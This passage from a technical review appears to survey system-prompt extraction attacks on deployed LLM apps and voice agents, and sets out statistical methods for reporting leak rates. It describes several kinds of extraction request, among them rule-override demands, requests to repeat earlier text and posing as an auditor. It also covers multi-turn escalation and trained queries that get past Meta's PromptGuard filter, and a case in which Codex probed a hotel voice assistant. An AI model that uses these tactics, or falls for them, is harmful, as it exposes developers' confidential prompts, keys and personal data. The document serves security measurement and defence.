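They also attribute resistance to the builders' precautions rather than the base model. They asked each GPT which base model it used. The GPTs that failed all seven attacks named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, as did ten of the 21 that resisted all seven. The other 11 refused to answer. JustAsk's results show that models can be wrong about their own identity, so their answers are weak evidence about what made some GPTs resistant.

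Yu and colleagues allowed three attempts and used a different sample and success rule from the later study, so the drop in success rate from their 97.2% to 92.9% doesn't show that custom GPTs became safer. According to Ogundoyin and colleagues, a third study, *A First Look at GPT Apps*, retrieved the instructions of more than 7,000 custom GPTs and found nearly 90% vulnerable.

In the laboratory, Wang and colleagues put undefended custom GPT prompts into GPT-4 Turbo and recovered nearly all of them, which makes high rates in the field plausible. Most custom GPTs of that period would probably have printed their instructions on request. The checks in the field studies were too loose to show whether the share was nearer 80% or 97%.

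### LeakAgent's 12 out of 12

Nie and colleagues report the highest rate, 100%, for LeakAgent, originally called PrivAgent. They used reinforcement learning to train its query-writing model against GPT-4o with known system prompts, then sent the resulting queries to 12 popular applications from the GPT Store's leaderboard.

All 12 attacks counted as successes. Outside researchers who knew the field judged whether each extracted text was related to its application. This test is very easy to pass, because a custom GPT has a public name and description, and a model could invent a prompt that is clearly related to them. The furniture shop's agent would pass by saying that it helps customers with returns.

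The experiment with known prompts gives a better idea of LeakAgent's accuracy. Against GPT-4o, the best reply it obtained for each of the 58 test prompts had an average similarity to the true text of about 0.75, where 1 is a perfect copy. LeakAgent therefore recovered much of the text, but was far from extracting all 58 prompts in full. With Claude 3 Haiku, the average was only 0.53.

The researchers tried four other methods on the same 12 applications. PLeak succeeded on two, handwritten requests on nine, and an automated method that randomly changes known requests on ten. An AI agent that revised its requests after each reply succeeded on 11. LeakAgent succeeded on only one more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

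The difference was larger when the researchers put PromptGuard, a Meta filter that blocks user messages that look like attacks, in front of the applications. The three methods that had done well no longer succeeded on any application, while LeakAgent's queries still got through on all 12 and PLeak's on two. This is reasonable evidence that the trained queries don't resemble the known attacks that the filter recognises. It doesn't show that the recovered texts were any more accurate, because the outside judges used the same loose test.

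Nie and colleagues say that the results of training depend on the random starting point and that some training runs failed altogether.

### Six platforms in 2026

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (June 2026) is the most carefully checked of the large field studies. It covers 1,200 applications, 200 on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent-building services of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The researchers chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category. They took attack messages from public security projects and sent each message to each application ten times.

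The researchers accepted a leak as genuine in one of two ways. Where they could find contact details, they asked the developer whether the text was the real prompt. Otherwise, the text had to appear with consistent meaning in at least seven of ten replies to the same message, and two researchers then had to confirm it separately.

By these rules, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (88.7%) leaked. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. The researchers replaced the platforms' names with letters, so readers can't compare the GPT Store's rate with the results of the earlier studies of custom GPTs. Applications on one platform may also share a model and filters, so they are not fully independent.

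Requiring seven consistent replies out of ten is stricter than accepting a single reply that looks right, but a model can repeat an invented prompt as easily as a real one. The rule can also miss real leaks, since an application that prints its prompt in three conversations out of ten would not count. The results combine leaks that developers confirmed with leaks that only passed the consistency test, although the confirmed ones are much better evidence.

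About 52% of the leaking applications had a prompt that told the model to keep its instructions secret. This share doesn't directly measure how well such bans work, because outsiders don't know how many of the 136 applications that did not leak also had one. But the leak rate for prompts with a ban must be between about 80% and 100%. Roughly 553 of the 1,064 leaking prompts had a ban and 511 did not. If all 136 applications that did not leak had a ban, then 553 of 689 prompts with a ban leaked, compared with all 511 without one. If none of the 136 did, every prompt with a ban leaked.

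Even on the assumption most favourable to bans, about four in five prompts with a ban leaked. In Wang and colleagues' laboratory test, by contrast, bans nearly eliminated leaks from GPT-4 Turbo. The platforms may have run models that follow bans less well, and newer attack messages may get past bans more easily. Some texts that passed the consistency test could also be inventions, which would make bans look weaker than they are.

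All of the recovered texts described the application's task and rules. About 5% included details of its tools and workflows, a similar share included material from private documents, and 2.9% contained personal details of the developer, such as a phone number or home address. Another 1.6%, or about 17 applications, exposed credentials or private technical addresses. The developer of one popular travel planner had put the access key for a mapping service in the prompt. Anyone who extracted the key could try to use the service at the developer's expense.

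All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem a medium-severity vulnerability and paid rewards, while the other four gave no formal rating. These responses show that the companies took the problem seriously, but they did not verify each of the 1,064 prompts.

### Why collections give no success rate

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) merges four public collections into a set of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, some leaked and some reconstructed. Researchers can use such a set to study what prompts tend to contain and how they change over time, but not to measure how often extraction works, because contributors record the prompts they obtained and leave out the applications where they failed.

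The missing applications also affect what a collection suggests about prompts in general. *AISPA* (2026), which examines leaked prompts for their effects on users, warns that its set may overrepresent products that are easy to extract from. For example, if companies that forbid disclosure in their prompts also tend to have better filters, a collection would understate how common such bans are.

### Ordinary questions about tools and limits

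An attacker can also learn useful facts without asking for the prompt. In a 2026 study, Akamai tested what public assistants reveal about themselves when a visitor asks plain questions. Akamai sells security products for websites and AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in finding a problem. It uses the results to argue that companies need real-time filters for conversations.

Akamai's study covered assistants on more than 170 websites, drawn from a Cisco ranking of the 500,000 most popular. It included only assistants from specialist chatbot vendors, not those that companies had built themselves, because Akamai assumed without testing that specialists would probably have better protection. The testers asked single questions about what the assistant could do, what it had to refuse, which documents it could search and which tools it could use. They did not build up to a question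 over several turns or try to extract a system prompt.

Questions about capabilities succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 40% for questions about limits. Questions about whether the assistant could search documents or a knowledge base succeeded 54% of the time, and in every successful reply the assistant said it could.

The replies only describe capabilities, which an assistant may normally do, so none of these figures is an extraction rate. The descriptions may also be wrong, since a model can claim a tool it doesn't have.

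Akamai argues that such answers let an attacker write a more convincing request later. For example, if the furniture shop's agent says that it reads customers' support tickets, an attacker could plant an instruction in a ticket. HouYi offers some support for this. It first learns what an application does from ordinary replies, and it then stole prompts from three of the ten applications that had resisted every known request. But HouYi also changed the form of the attack message, so its success doesn't show how much the background information helped. Akamai didn't measure that either, because it only asked the questions and did not attempt the attacks they might lead to.

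## Tests of deployed voice agents

A voice agent has a system prompt, as a chat agent does, but the tester has to ask for it aloud and listen to the answer. The question can fail to reach the model, and a real leak can come back as garbled text. Very few people have published tests of deployed voice agents, and one vendor's headline figures come from an experiment that did not test them.

### Two ways to build a voice agent

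One design for a voice agent links three programs. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. *Build an Outbound Telephony Agent*, a guide from the speech software company Deepgram, shows how to set up such a chain on an ordinary phone line. The system prompt goes to the language model, which handles only text, like the chat agents in earlier sections.

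The other design uses a single model that takes in speech and produces speech. Twilio, which connects software to the phone network, has a guide to running OpenAI's speech model on a call. The developer still writes a system message to control the model's behaviour, so this design also has a prompt to extract.

In a voice agent that chains speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis, a probe can fail before it reaches the model. Deepgram's *Prompting Voice Agents* warns developers that recognition can get words wrong, synthesis can mispronounce them and the model can make things up. Suppose a tester asks a furniture shop's phone agent about its instructions, and the recogniser transcribes the word as "constructions". The agent replies that it can't help with building furniture. The tester may record this as a refusal, although the model never received the original question.

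Converting the answer to speech can also lose information. Synthetic speech can mispronounce a product name, and capital letters, brackets and line breaks have no sound. A tester who hears a leaked prompt therefore can't recover its layout, even from a perfect recording.

A speech-to-speech model has no separate transcription step, but it can still misunderstand speech. xmhatx (2026), who worked on a guide to testing voice agents, said in an online discussion of the guide that background noise or a remark to someone else in the room can affect what such a model understands. xmhatx had also noticed that gentle, unsure requests often worked better than commanding ones, but gave no counts. Tone of voice matters less in a chain that transcribes speech first, because a plain transcript contains only the words.

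An automated tester also needs speech software to turn each question into speech and each answer into text. One exchange with a chained agent then involves four conversions between speech and text, two on each side, and an error in any of them can change the result. With a speech-to-speech agent, only the tester's two conversions remain.

### How a phone call limits an attempt

Developers usually want short spoken replies. Deepgram recommends one or two sentences per turn, because longer replies take longer to start and callers interrupt them. An agent built this way is unlikely to read out its whole prompt, even if it does not refuse to disclose it.

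Reading a long prompt aloud would also be slow. Deepgram allows prompts of up to 25,000 characters when it supplies the language model. At six characters per word, including spaces, and 150 words per minute, a prompt of that length would take about 28 minutes. The furniture shop's 25 words would take ten seconds. For anything much longer, the tester has to collect fragments over many turns, and each turn can add a recognition error.

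Long pauses can also disrupt automated tests. In *We jailbroke Grok's AI companion*, Hamming, a company that sells tests of voice agents, describes 14 calls to Ani, a voice companion from xAI. Ani took 4.5 seconds on average to start speaking, three times Hamming's target. A testing program that waited only three seconds would often record silence as a failure or ask its next question while Ani was answering.

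The agent may also end the conversation or transfer the caller to a person. One of the prompt templates in *AI Prompts*, a help page from the phone provider VoIP.ms, instructs the agent to answer what it knows and otherwise transfer the caller to the right place. A question about hidden instructions could easily trigger that rule. The attempt would then end without a leak or a refusal, and the tester would have to explain the call to an employee.

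The attack success rate depends on whether the tester counts transferred calls. Suppose that of 20 calls to the furniture shop, two reveal part of the prompt, ten end in refusals and eight are transferred. The rate is 10% of all calls (2/20) but 17% of the calls that stayed with the agent (2/12). The first figure measures how often attacks succeed against the whole service. The second comes closer to measuring the model, but it could mislead if the agent transfers the callers whose questions are most likely to work.

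### Why exact matching misses spoken leaks

Transcription errors make exact matching a poor test for spoken prompts. If a recogniser gets each word right with probability *a*, and errors are independent, the chance that it transcribes a passage of *n* words perfectly is

P(perfect) = aⁿ

At 95% accuracy per word, a 50-word passage has a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of being transcribed perfectly and contains 2.5 wrong words on average. The next table gives the chance of a perfect transcript at three levels of accuracy.

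| Accuracy per word | 25 words (the furniture shop's prompt) | 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 27.7% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 77.8% | 60.5% |

Suppose a tester makes 100 calls to an agent, and in 40 of them the agent reads out the same 50 words of its prompt correctly. If the transcription gets 95% of words right, exact matching would find about three of the 40 leaks, and the tester would report a success rate of 3% instead of 40%.

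In principle, the tester could correct for this with the formula for an imperfect judge, using a sensitivity of 0.077. If exact matching never raises a false alarm, the corrected rate is 3% divided by 0.077, or about 39%. But the correction also magnifies random variation. Finding one perfect transcript instead of three would give an estimate of 13%, and finding six would give 78%.

Allowing for some errors from the start works better. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's approximate match, for example, accepts a text that contains 90% of the prompt in the right order. A 50-word passage may have up to five wrong words, so at 95% word accuracy about 96% of real leaks would pass. The rule also accepts a transcript that is missing a "not", so someone still has to check the meaning.

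Real transcription errors aren't independent, which can raise or lower the share of perfect transcripts. Suppose half the calls have a clear line and perfect transcription, while the other half have 90% accuracy. The average is still 95%, but about 50% of the transcripts of a 50-word passage would be perfect. But if the passage contains a brand name that the recogniser always gets wrong, no transcript would be perfect.

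Transcription errors also make it harder to check whether two separate conversations produced the same text. At 95% word accuracy, the chance that two transcripts of a 50-word passage are both perfect is about 0.6%. Listening again to the disputed words in saved recordings is more reliable than comparing two faulty transcripts.

A planted secret has the same problem. If an agent spelled out a 16-character code and the tester's software recognised each character with 95% accuracy, the software would get the whole code right 44% of the time. Letters such as B and D also sound alike, and the agent might not say which letters are capitals. Serpa and colleagues audited only text-only models, so they did not face these difficulties.

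### The hotel-room assistant

The most detailed public account of a prompt extraction by voice is *Autonomous capabilities study of a hotel voice AI* (Boris Starkov, May 2026). Starkov describes finding a small box in a Singapore hotel room that offered to help guests. He asked for its system prompt, and it refused.

Starkov then handed the job to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and gave it access to ElevenLabs' speech service. Codex first wrote a fixed list of questions and a program to save the answers. He told it to listen to each answer before choosing the next question. Codex also tried different voices, speeds and pauses to find the combination that the device recognized best.

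Codex asked the device 115 questions over a couple of hours. The device did not detect 23 of them (20%), which Starkov attributed to old speech recognition, and it may have misheard some of the other 92.

Most of the questions were not attempts to extract the prompt. Codex began with the time, the weather and the opening hours of the pool and gym, then asked what tools the assistant had. It listed some expected ones, such as ordering room cleaning, and one called "Chinese New Year". It could not open the door or say who had stayed in the room before, but it wrote some computer code on request.

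Codex then tried to extract the system prompt. The device refused when Codex told it to disregard its rules, cited a safety audit, asked it to spell the prompt out, or asked it to translate the prompt into Mandarin. It then answered a request to repeat earlier text. According to Starkov, the reply showed that the developer had told the assistant to "pretend to be happy" and never to talk about Taiwan.

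This is a single case on one device, and Starkov had no ground truth to compare the reply with. The device had also given him the wrong number for the Singapore police, so it could state false things confidently. He asked Claude to write a security report and sent it to the company behind the assistant, which had not replied when he published.

The instruction to pretend to be happy is stronger evidence of a hidden prompt than the rule about Taiwan. It is a strange detail for a model to invent, although a model asked about its instructions could describe its cheerful manner in those words. The rule about Taiwan is weaker evidence because a developer could also train a base model to avoid the subject. Starkov does not report whether the same request produced the same text in a new conversation. Even if both instructions are genuine, they may be only part of the prompt.

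The last request, unlike the one for a translation, did not mention the system prompt. Its success is consistent with mismatched generalisation, in which a model refuses familiar kinds of request but not unfamiliar ones. However, Codex reports only one success, and the device picked up speech poorly, so some of the earlier requests may have failed because they reached the model in a distorted form.

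The case also gives no useful success rate. One disclosure in 115 questions is 0.9%, and one in the 92 that the device detected is 1.1%, but both totals include many questions about swimming pools rather than the prompt. Starkov describes about six requests for the prompt, including his own, but testing continued until one of them worked. The number of separate conversations is also unclear because it depends on how much the device remembered between questions.

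The case does show that automated voice testing is practical with ordinary tools, but it is slow. Codex managed about one question a minute. At that pace, testing one agent with 20 conversations of ten turns each would take more than three hours.

### Other tests of live products

An older report, SplxAI's *Voice Prompt Injection on OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2024), describes the other known public case of prompt extraction by voice. The company's testers say they easily got ChatGPT's voice feature to leak its system prompt. Like Starkov's, the report covers one product, and "easily" doesn't specify how many attempts the testers made or how many failed.

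Hamming's 14 calls to Ani had a different goal, which was to jailbreak the companion. The testers gave it a new role, as a human with opinions of her own, and got it to make disturbing statements about humanity. Hamming does not claim to have recovered any of Ani's instructions, and does not say how many of the calls succeeded.

Several security researchers have presented tools for testing voice agents without publishing results. At the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026, Willie Zhang of the security firm ProCircular presented a poster, *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*. His open-source tool calls voice agents by phone, speaks its probes with synthetic speech, transcribes the replies and searches the transcripts for signs that a probe worked.

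The poster's abstract includes the question of whether a caller can get an agent "to reveal its system prompt out loud", but no answer. It doesn't include any agent names, number of calls or success rate. ProCircular's press release (2026) adds the time and place of Zhang's talk, but no findings. The poster is evidence that someone has automated the method, but not that phone agents leak their prompts.

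Two other conference abstracts are similar. Cardinale (2026), in *I Called Your AI Agent and It Told Me Everything*, promised a repeatable method for testing voice agents, including attacks that use phone keypad tones, but the abstract reports no test results. A talk on OWASP's November 2026 conference programme covers defences for voice agents against threats including system prompt extraction. It advises developers to assume that an attacker will succeed in manipulating the model, and to build the security boundaries into the surrounding systems.

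Commercial secrecy may explain part of the gap. Weitzman, a co-founder of the speech company Speechify, writes in *Red-Teaming Your Voice Agent* that most teams keep the results of such tests private. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks in audio agents, found that researchers had rarely tested attacks that extract an agent's stored memories. Memories are not system prompts, but extracting them is a similar enough problem that this finding is some evidence that there is also little academic work on extracting prompts from voice agents.

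The field evidence on prompt extraction from voice agents consists of two reports, each on a single product. Neither gives an extraction rate or compares the recovered text with the actual prompt. The reports make it plausible that other voice agents leak their prompts, but they are not enough to estimate how many do.

### What Aegis tested

Controlled experiments could fill some of this gap, but the largest one on voice agents covers only a closely related subject. In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) built simulated voice agents for a bank, an IT help desk and a delivery company. They gave each agent a system prompt, tools and a database, and ran the agents on seven models, all now old, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2 Audio.

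The attacker was a program running on GPT-4o that chose each message based on the conversation so far. It played five characters, including an impatient customer, a technical expert and someone pretending to work for the company. Each character made ten attempts at each of five kinds of attack, for a total of 250 conversations per model, each up to ten turns long. The researchers transcribed the audio and had a language model judge whether the agent had complied.

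The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the seven models. In the first condition, the agent could read customer records directly. In the second, it could only query the database and see the results.

| Attack | Direct access to records | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past identity checks | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Obtaining private data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Gaining extra privileges | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
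| Planting false instructions or records | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Wasting the agent's time | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

"Private data" here means things like account balances, shipment details and internal network addresses. None of these rows measures disclosure of the system prompt, so the 27.8% is not a leak rate for prompts.

The fall to zero doesn't apply to system prompts either. A company can keep customer records out of the model's input and have other software check each query, but the system prompt has to be in that input.

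Two inconsistencies also call for caution about the exact rates. The design implies 50 attempts per model for each kind of attack, but GPT-4o's 10.4% rate for identity checks would then mean 5.2 successes, a mismatch that Li, Chen and Wei do not explain. The text also mentions a rate of 20.8% for attacks on identity checks, but the highest rate in the results table is 18.0%.

Aegis is still useful for planning a test of prompt extraction. Human callers got past identity checks more often than the program did with its synthetic voice, so automated calls may underestimate what a skilled person could achieve. The choice of character usually changed results by no more than a few percentage points. The sex of the attacker's voice also had small effects. Against GPT-4o's identity checks, for example, a male voice succeeded 10.0% of the time and a female voice 11.6%, a difference that could be due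 to chance.

Li, Chen and Wei also published system prompts for their agents. The bank's prompt includes an instruction to answer in one or two sentences, a list of the agent's functions and a way to end the call. Another team could run the same agents, try to extract these prompts by voice and compare the transcripts with the true text. They would have to make sure that the model hadn't already learned the prompts from the paper, for example by changing some details.

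### Where 19.5% and 92.7% come from

Dixit (2026) gives success rates for extracting a voice agent's system prompt in *Why Multi-Turn Red Teaming Works*, a blog post from Cekura, a company that sells tests for voice agents. He writes that asking the agent for its prompt succeeds 19.5% of the time, and that the rate rises to 92.7% when the tester spreads the same objective over a longer conversation.

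Dixit credits the numbers to X-Teaming, a system that uses several AI agents to plan and carry out jailbreaks. Both numbers appear in *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), but they measure something different.

| | In Dixit's post | In the X-Teaming paper |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A voice agent | One text model, Llama 3 8B, with extra training against multi-turn attacks |
| Goal | Revealing the system prompt | Producing harmful content from a standard list |
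| 19.5% | A single direct question | Conversations of two turns |
| 92.7% | A multi-turn conversation | Conversations of eight turns |

The experiment therefore involved no voice agents and no prompt extraction. The attacker had two turns, and it had ten plans for each harmful request, each with its own character and strategy, so the 19.5% is not the rate for a single question or a single attempt.

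The numbers come from a side experiment in which Rahman and colleagues varied conversation length. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 41 harmful requests, of which eight succeeded at two turns, 38 at eight turns and 36 (87.8%) at ten turns. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the rate fell at ten turns because long conversations may distract both models, but a difference of two requests is too small to need an explanation.

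Such figures can be unsteady. In another part of the same experiment, with seven turns and otherwise the same settings, the success rate was 70.7% (29 of 41). One additional turn is unlikely to explain nine more successes, so chance may account for some of the rise.

The paper gives good evidence that multi-turn jailbreaks work on text models. In the main test, X-Teaming's success rate ranged from 67.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98.1% on DeepSeek V3. Gradual approaches would probably also help extract system prompts from voice agents, but the effect could be much larger or smaller. A longer phone call also gives the agent more chances to mishear the tester or transfer the call.

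Dixit illustrates his claim with a conversation in which a caller poses as a member of a testing team. By the eighth turn, the agent has named an internal function and two data fields, and the conversation receives the top score of 5. The post doesn't say whether this was a real call. If it was, the agent revealed at most a fragment of its prompt, and someone would have to check that the function exists. Dixit treats scores of 4 and 5 as real vulnerabilities, while Rahman and colleagues counted only a 5 as success, so his rule could give a higher success rate for the same conversations.

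He adds that attacks work because the attacker plays a realistic character, such as an auditor or IT worker. The Aegis results offer little support for this, since changing the character barely changed the success rate. They don't refute it either, because every Aegis attacker played a character, leaving no plain caller for comparison. Cekura's customers run tests of this kind on real voice agents, so the company may be able to publish actual extraction rates, along with the number of agents and calls tested.

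## What small samples and repeated attempts can show

A company that runs one agent mostly cares about the success rate per attempt on that agent, while someone surveying a market wants the success rate per agent, meaning the share of agents that leak their system prompts within a set number of attempts.

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on the furniture shop's agent and 20 of them reveal part of its prompt. The chance that a single attempt on this agent succeeds is then probably between 13% and 29%. But the test covers only one agent, so it provides just one observation for estimating the share of shops' agents that leak. A 95% interval for one success in one trial runs from 2.5% to 100%, so the 100 attempts provide almost no information about other shops' agents.

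### Why 100 attempts on one agent are not 100 agents

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty in a model's average test score: the choice of questions and the randomness of each answer. The same reasoning applies to agents. If a tester makes K attempts on each of n randomly chosen agents, the variance of the average success rate is

Var = (V_between + V_within / K) / n

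V_between measures how much the per-attempt chance differs from agent to agent, and V_within measures how much the outcome varies between attempts on the same agent. Adding agents reduces both terms, but adding attempts per agent reduces only the second.

In Miller's worked example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. The table applies those values to three ways of dividing 100 attempts. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average.

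| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 agents, one attempt each | 5 percentage points |
| 10 agents, ten attempts each | 10 percentage points |
| One agent, 100 attempts | 29 percentage points |

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per agent and ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same agent. In this example ρ is 1/3. Ten attempts on each of ten agents therefore have a design effect of 4 and give as much information as 25 independent attempts, while a hundred attempts on one agent give as much as about three.

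*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems generated from templates. The average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Intervals that treated all the problems as independent were about as narrow in both cases, so with ten templates a nominal 95% interval contained the true average only 51% of the time.

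Statistical adjustments help when a study has enough groups. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions and were up to three times as large as naive standard errors on real tests. They can't correct for differences between agents in a study of one agent, because its data contain no information about those differences. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single code repository, an adjustment of this kind never produced an interval that contained the true score.

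### Intervals for ten or forty agents

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The usual method for a proportion relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples approximately follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If a share p̂ of n agents leaked, the interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

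Miller recommends such intervals for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these intervals fail for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

If eight of ten agents leak, the formula gives an interval of 55% to 105%, but no rate can exceed 100%. If all ten leak, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, which wrongly implies that a sample of ten establishes the rate with certainty. With ten agents, the formula gives an interval that has nonzero width and stays between 0% and 100% only when three to seven of them leak.

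There are two reasons for this. The formula uses the observed rate to estimate its own error, so an unrepresentative sample can also make the error look too small. It also assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but the possible counts are lopsided when the true rate is near 0 or 100%. If 90% of all agents leak, 35% of random samples of ten will contain only leaking agents, and each of those samples will give an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true rate. Larger samples reduce the problem, but in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, the 95% intervals still contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

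The Wilson interval avoids both faults by asking which true rates would make the observed result unsurprising. It calculates the error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, the result is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For eight of ten, this is (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or 49% to 94%.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the leak rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% probability. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low has that same probability. If all ten agents leak, the lower limit L satisfies L¹⁰ = 0.025, so L is 69%. If none leak, the upper limit U satisfies (1 − U)¹⁰ = 0.025, so U is 31%.

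| Agents that leaked | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55.2–104.8% | 49.0–94.3% | 44.4–97.5% |
| 31 of 36 | 74.8–97.4% | 71.3–93.9% | 70.5–95.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72.2–100% | 69.2–100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0–0% | 0–27.8% | 0–30.8% |

The second row shows the number of applications on which at least one HouYi attack worked. HouYi extracted a prompt from 13 of 36 applications, which gives a Wilson interval of 22% to 52%.

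Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals for ordinary use because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. But the exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage, so it is safer for a claim such as "at most 31% of these agents leak". A tester would have to test at least 72 agents and find no leaks to put the exact upper limit below 5%.

Both methods account only for chance in which agents were chosen. JustAsk's 41 successes in 41 models have an exact lower limit of 91%, but that figure doesn't account for the possibility that many of the recovered texts were not prompts. The intervals also assume random, independent selection, but agents that share a base model may all leak or all resist.

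### At least one success in k attempts

If each attempt on an agent succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of extracting the prompt, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Two reports on the same agent could therefore give success rates of 5% and 64% and both be correct, if the first measures success per attempt and the second measures success within 20 attempts.

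| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The formula applies to one agent at a time. Using an average over many agents in it is a mistake, because groups of agents with the same average can behave very differently. In each row of the next table, the average chance per attempt is 5%.

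| How the agents differ | Share that leak within 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every agent leaks in 5% of attempts | 64% |
| Half leak in 10% of attempts, half never leak | 44% |
| One in 20 leaks every time, the rest never leak | 5% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on jailbreaks. The results for each harmful request followed the formula. But for most models, the average success rate over 159 requests approached 100% much more slowly, because a few requests had a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

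To predict results for more attempts, a tester needs to know how the chance of success varies between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates of individual requests. From 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts to within two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The paper tested harmful requests to models, and nobody has published a similar check for prompt extraction from deployed agents.

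Repetition also matters in tests closer to deployed products. US government researchers tested agent hijacking, in which planted text makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. When they repeated each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, two independent tries would have been enough to reach 82%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a steeper rise for policy violations by agents. One query produced 20% to 60% of the targeted violations, depending on the model, and ten queries produced nearly all of them for most models.

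### What an adaptive tester changes

Attempts are independent if the outcome of one doesn't affect the chance of success in the next. This is plausible when a program sends the same message in 20 new conversations to an agent without memory, but false for an adaptive tester, who uses each reply to choose the next message. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that real adversaries tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences.

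The general formula replaces the single p with a separate chance for each attempt:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

Here p_j is the chance that attempt j succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. Suppose a tester has a 5% chance on each of the first ten attempts on the furniture shop's agent. From the refusals, the tester learns that the agent responds well to questions about returns, and the chance on each of the next ten attempts rises to 20%. The chance of at least one success in the 20 attempts is then 94%, compared with 64% if every attempt had a 5% chance.

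Dependence between attempts can also lower the tester's chance of success. If the shop blocks an account after five refusals, later attempts cannot succeed, and the total chance stays at 23%. An agent that remembers earlier conversations may become more cautious, and a vendor may change a filter during the test.

It is better to count an adaptive tester's whole sequence of attempts on an agent as one trial. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on programming agents, treats an adaptive attack with several passes as one trial with its own fixed budget. The tester can then report what share of agents leaked to this procedure within 20 attempts, but cannot use that share to calculate the chance of a leak on each attempt.

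### How testers alter a rate without meaning to

**Stopping at the first success** saves money and doesn't affect the share of agents found to leak within the allowed number of attempts, but it distorts the per-attempt rate. Suppose half the agents leak in 50% of attempts and half never leak, so the true average is 25%. A tester allows 20 attempts per agent and stops at the first leak. The leaking agents need two attempts on average, while the others use all 20. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives about 4.5%, because the resistant agents contribute most of the attempts. Calculating a rate for each agent and then averaging gives about 35%, because an agent that leaks on the first attempt counts as 100%.

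Stopping a study when the result looks good inflates the reported leak rate on average. Suppose half of all agents leak, and a tester tries a second agent only if the first doesn't leak. The reported rate will average 62.5% instead of 50%. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the tester chose the sample size without looking at the results. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) states in its conclusion that its stopping time depended on the data and that its intervals are only nominal.

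A tester who needs to check results along the way can plan four checks and use a 98.75% interval at each one, which keeps the total risk of error at or below 5%. Other methods allow a check after every result. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses e-processes, running measures of evidence that stay valid whenever the tester stops. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a simplified procedure that is easy to run, but states that it does not generally give valid intervals.

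When agents receive different numbers of attempts, the overall leak rate depends on how it is calculated. If one agent leaks once in two attempts and another never leaks in 18, the pooled rate is 5% (1/20), but the average of the two agents' rates is 25%. The share of agents that leak at least once also depends on the number of attempts, because an agent that received 200 attempts had more chances to leak than one that received two.

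A tester with complete records can often bring unequal budgets to a common level. If an agent leaked in c of n independent attempts, the estimated chance of at least one leak in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For two leaks in 20 attempts, the estimate for a budget of five is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 45%. This works only when k is no larger than n, and only if the tester didn't stop at the first leak.

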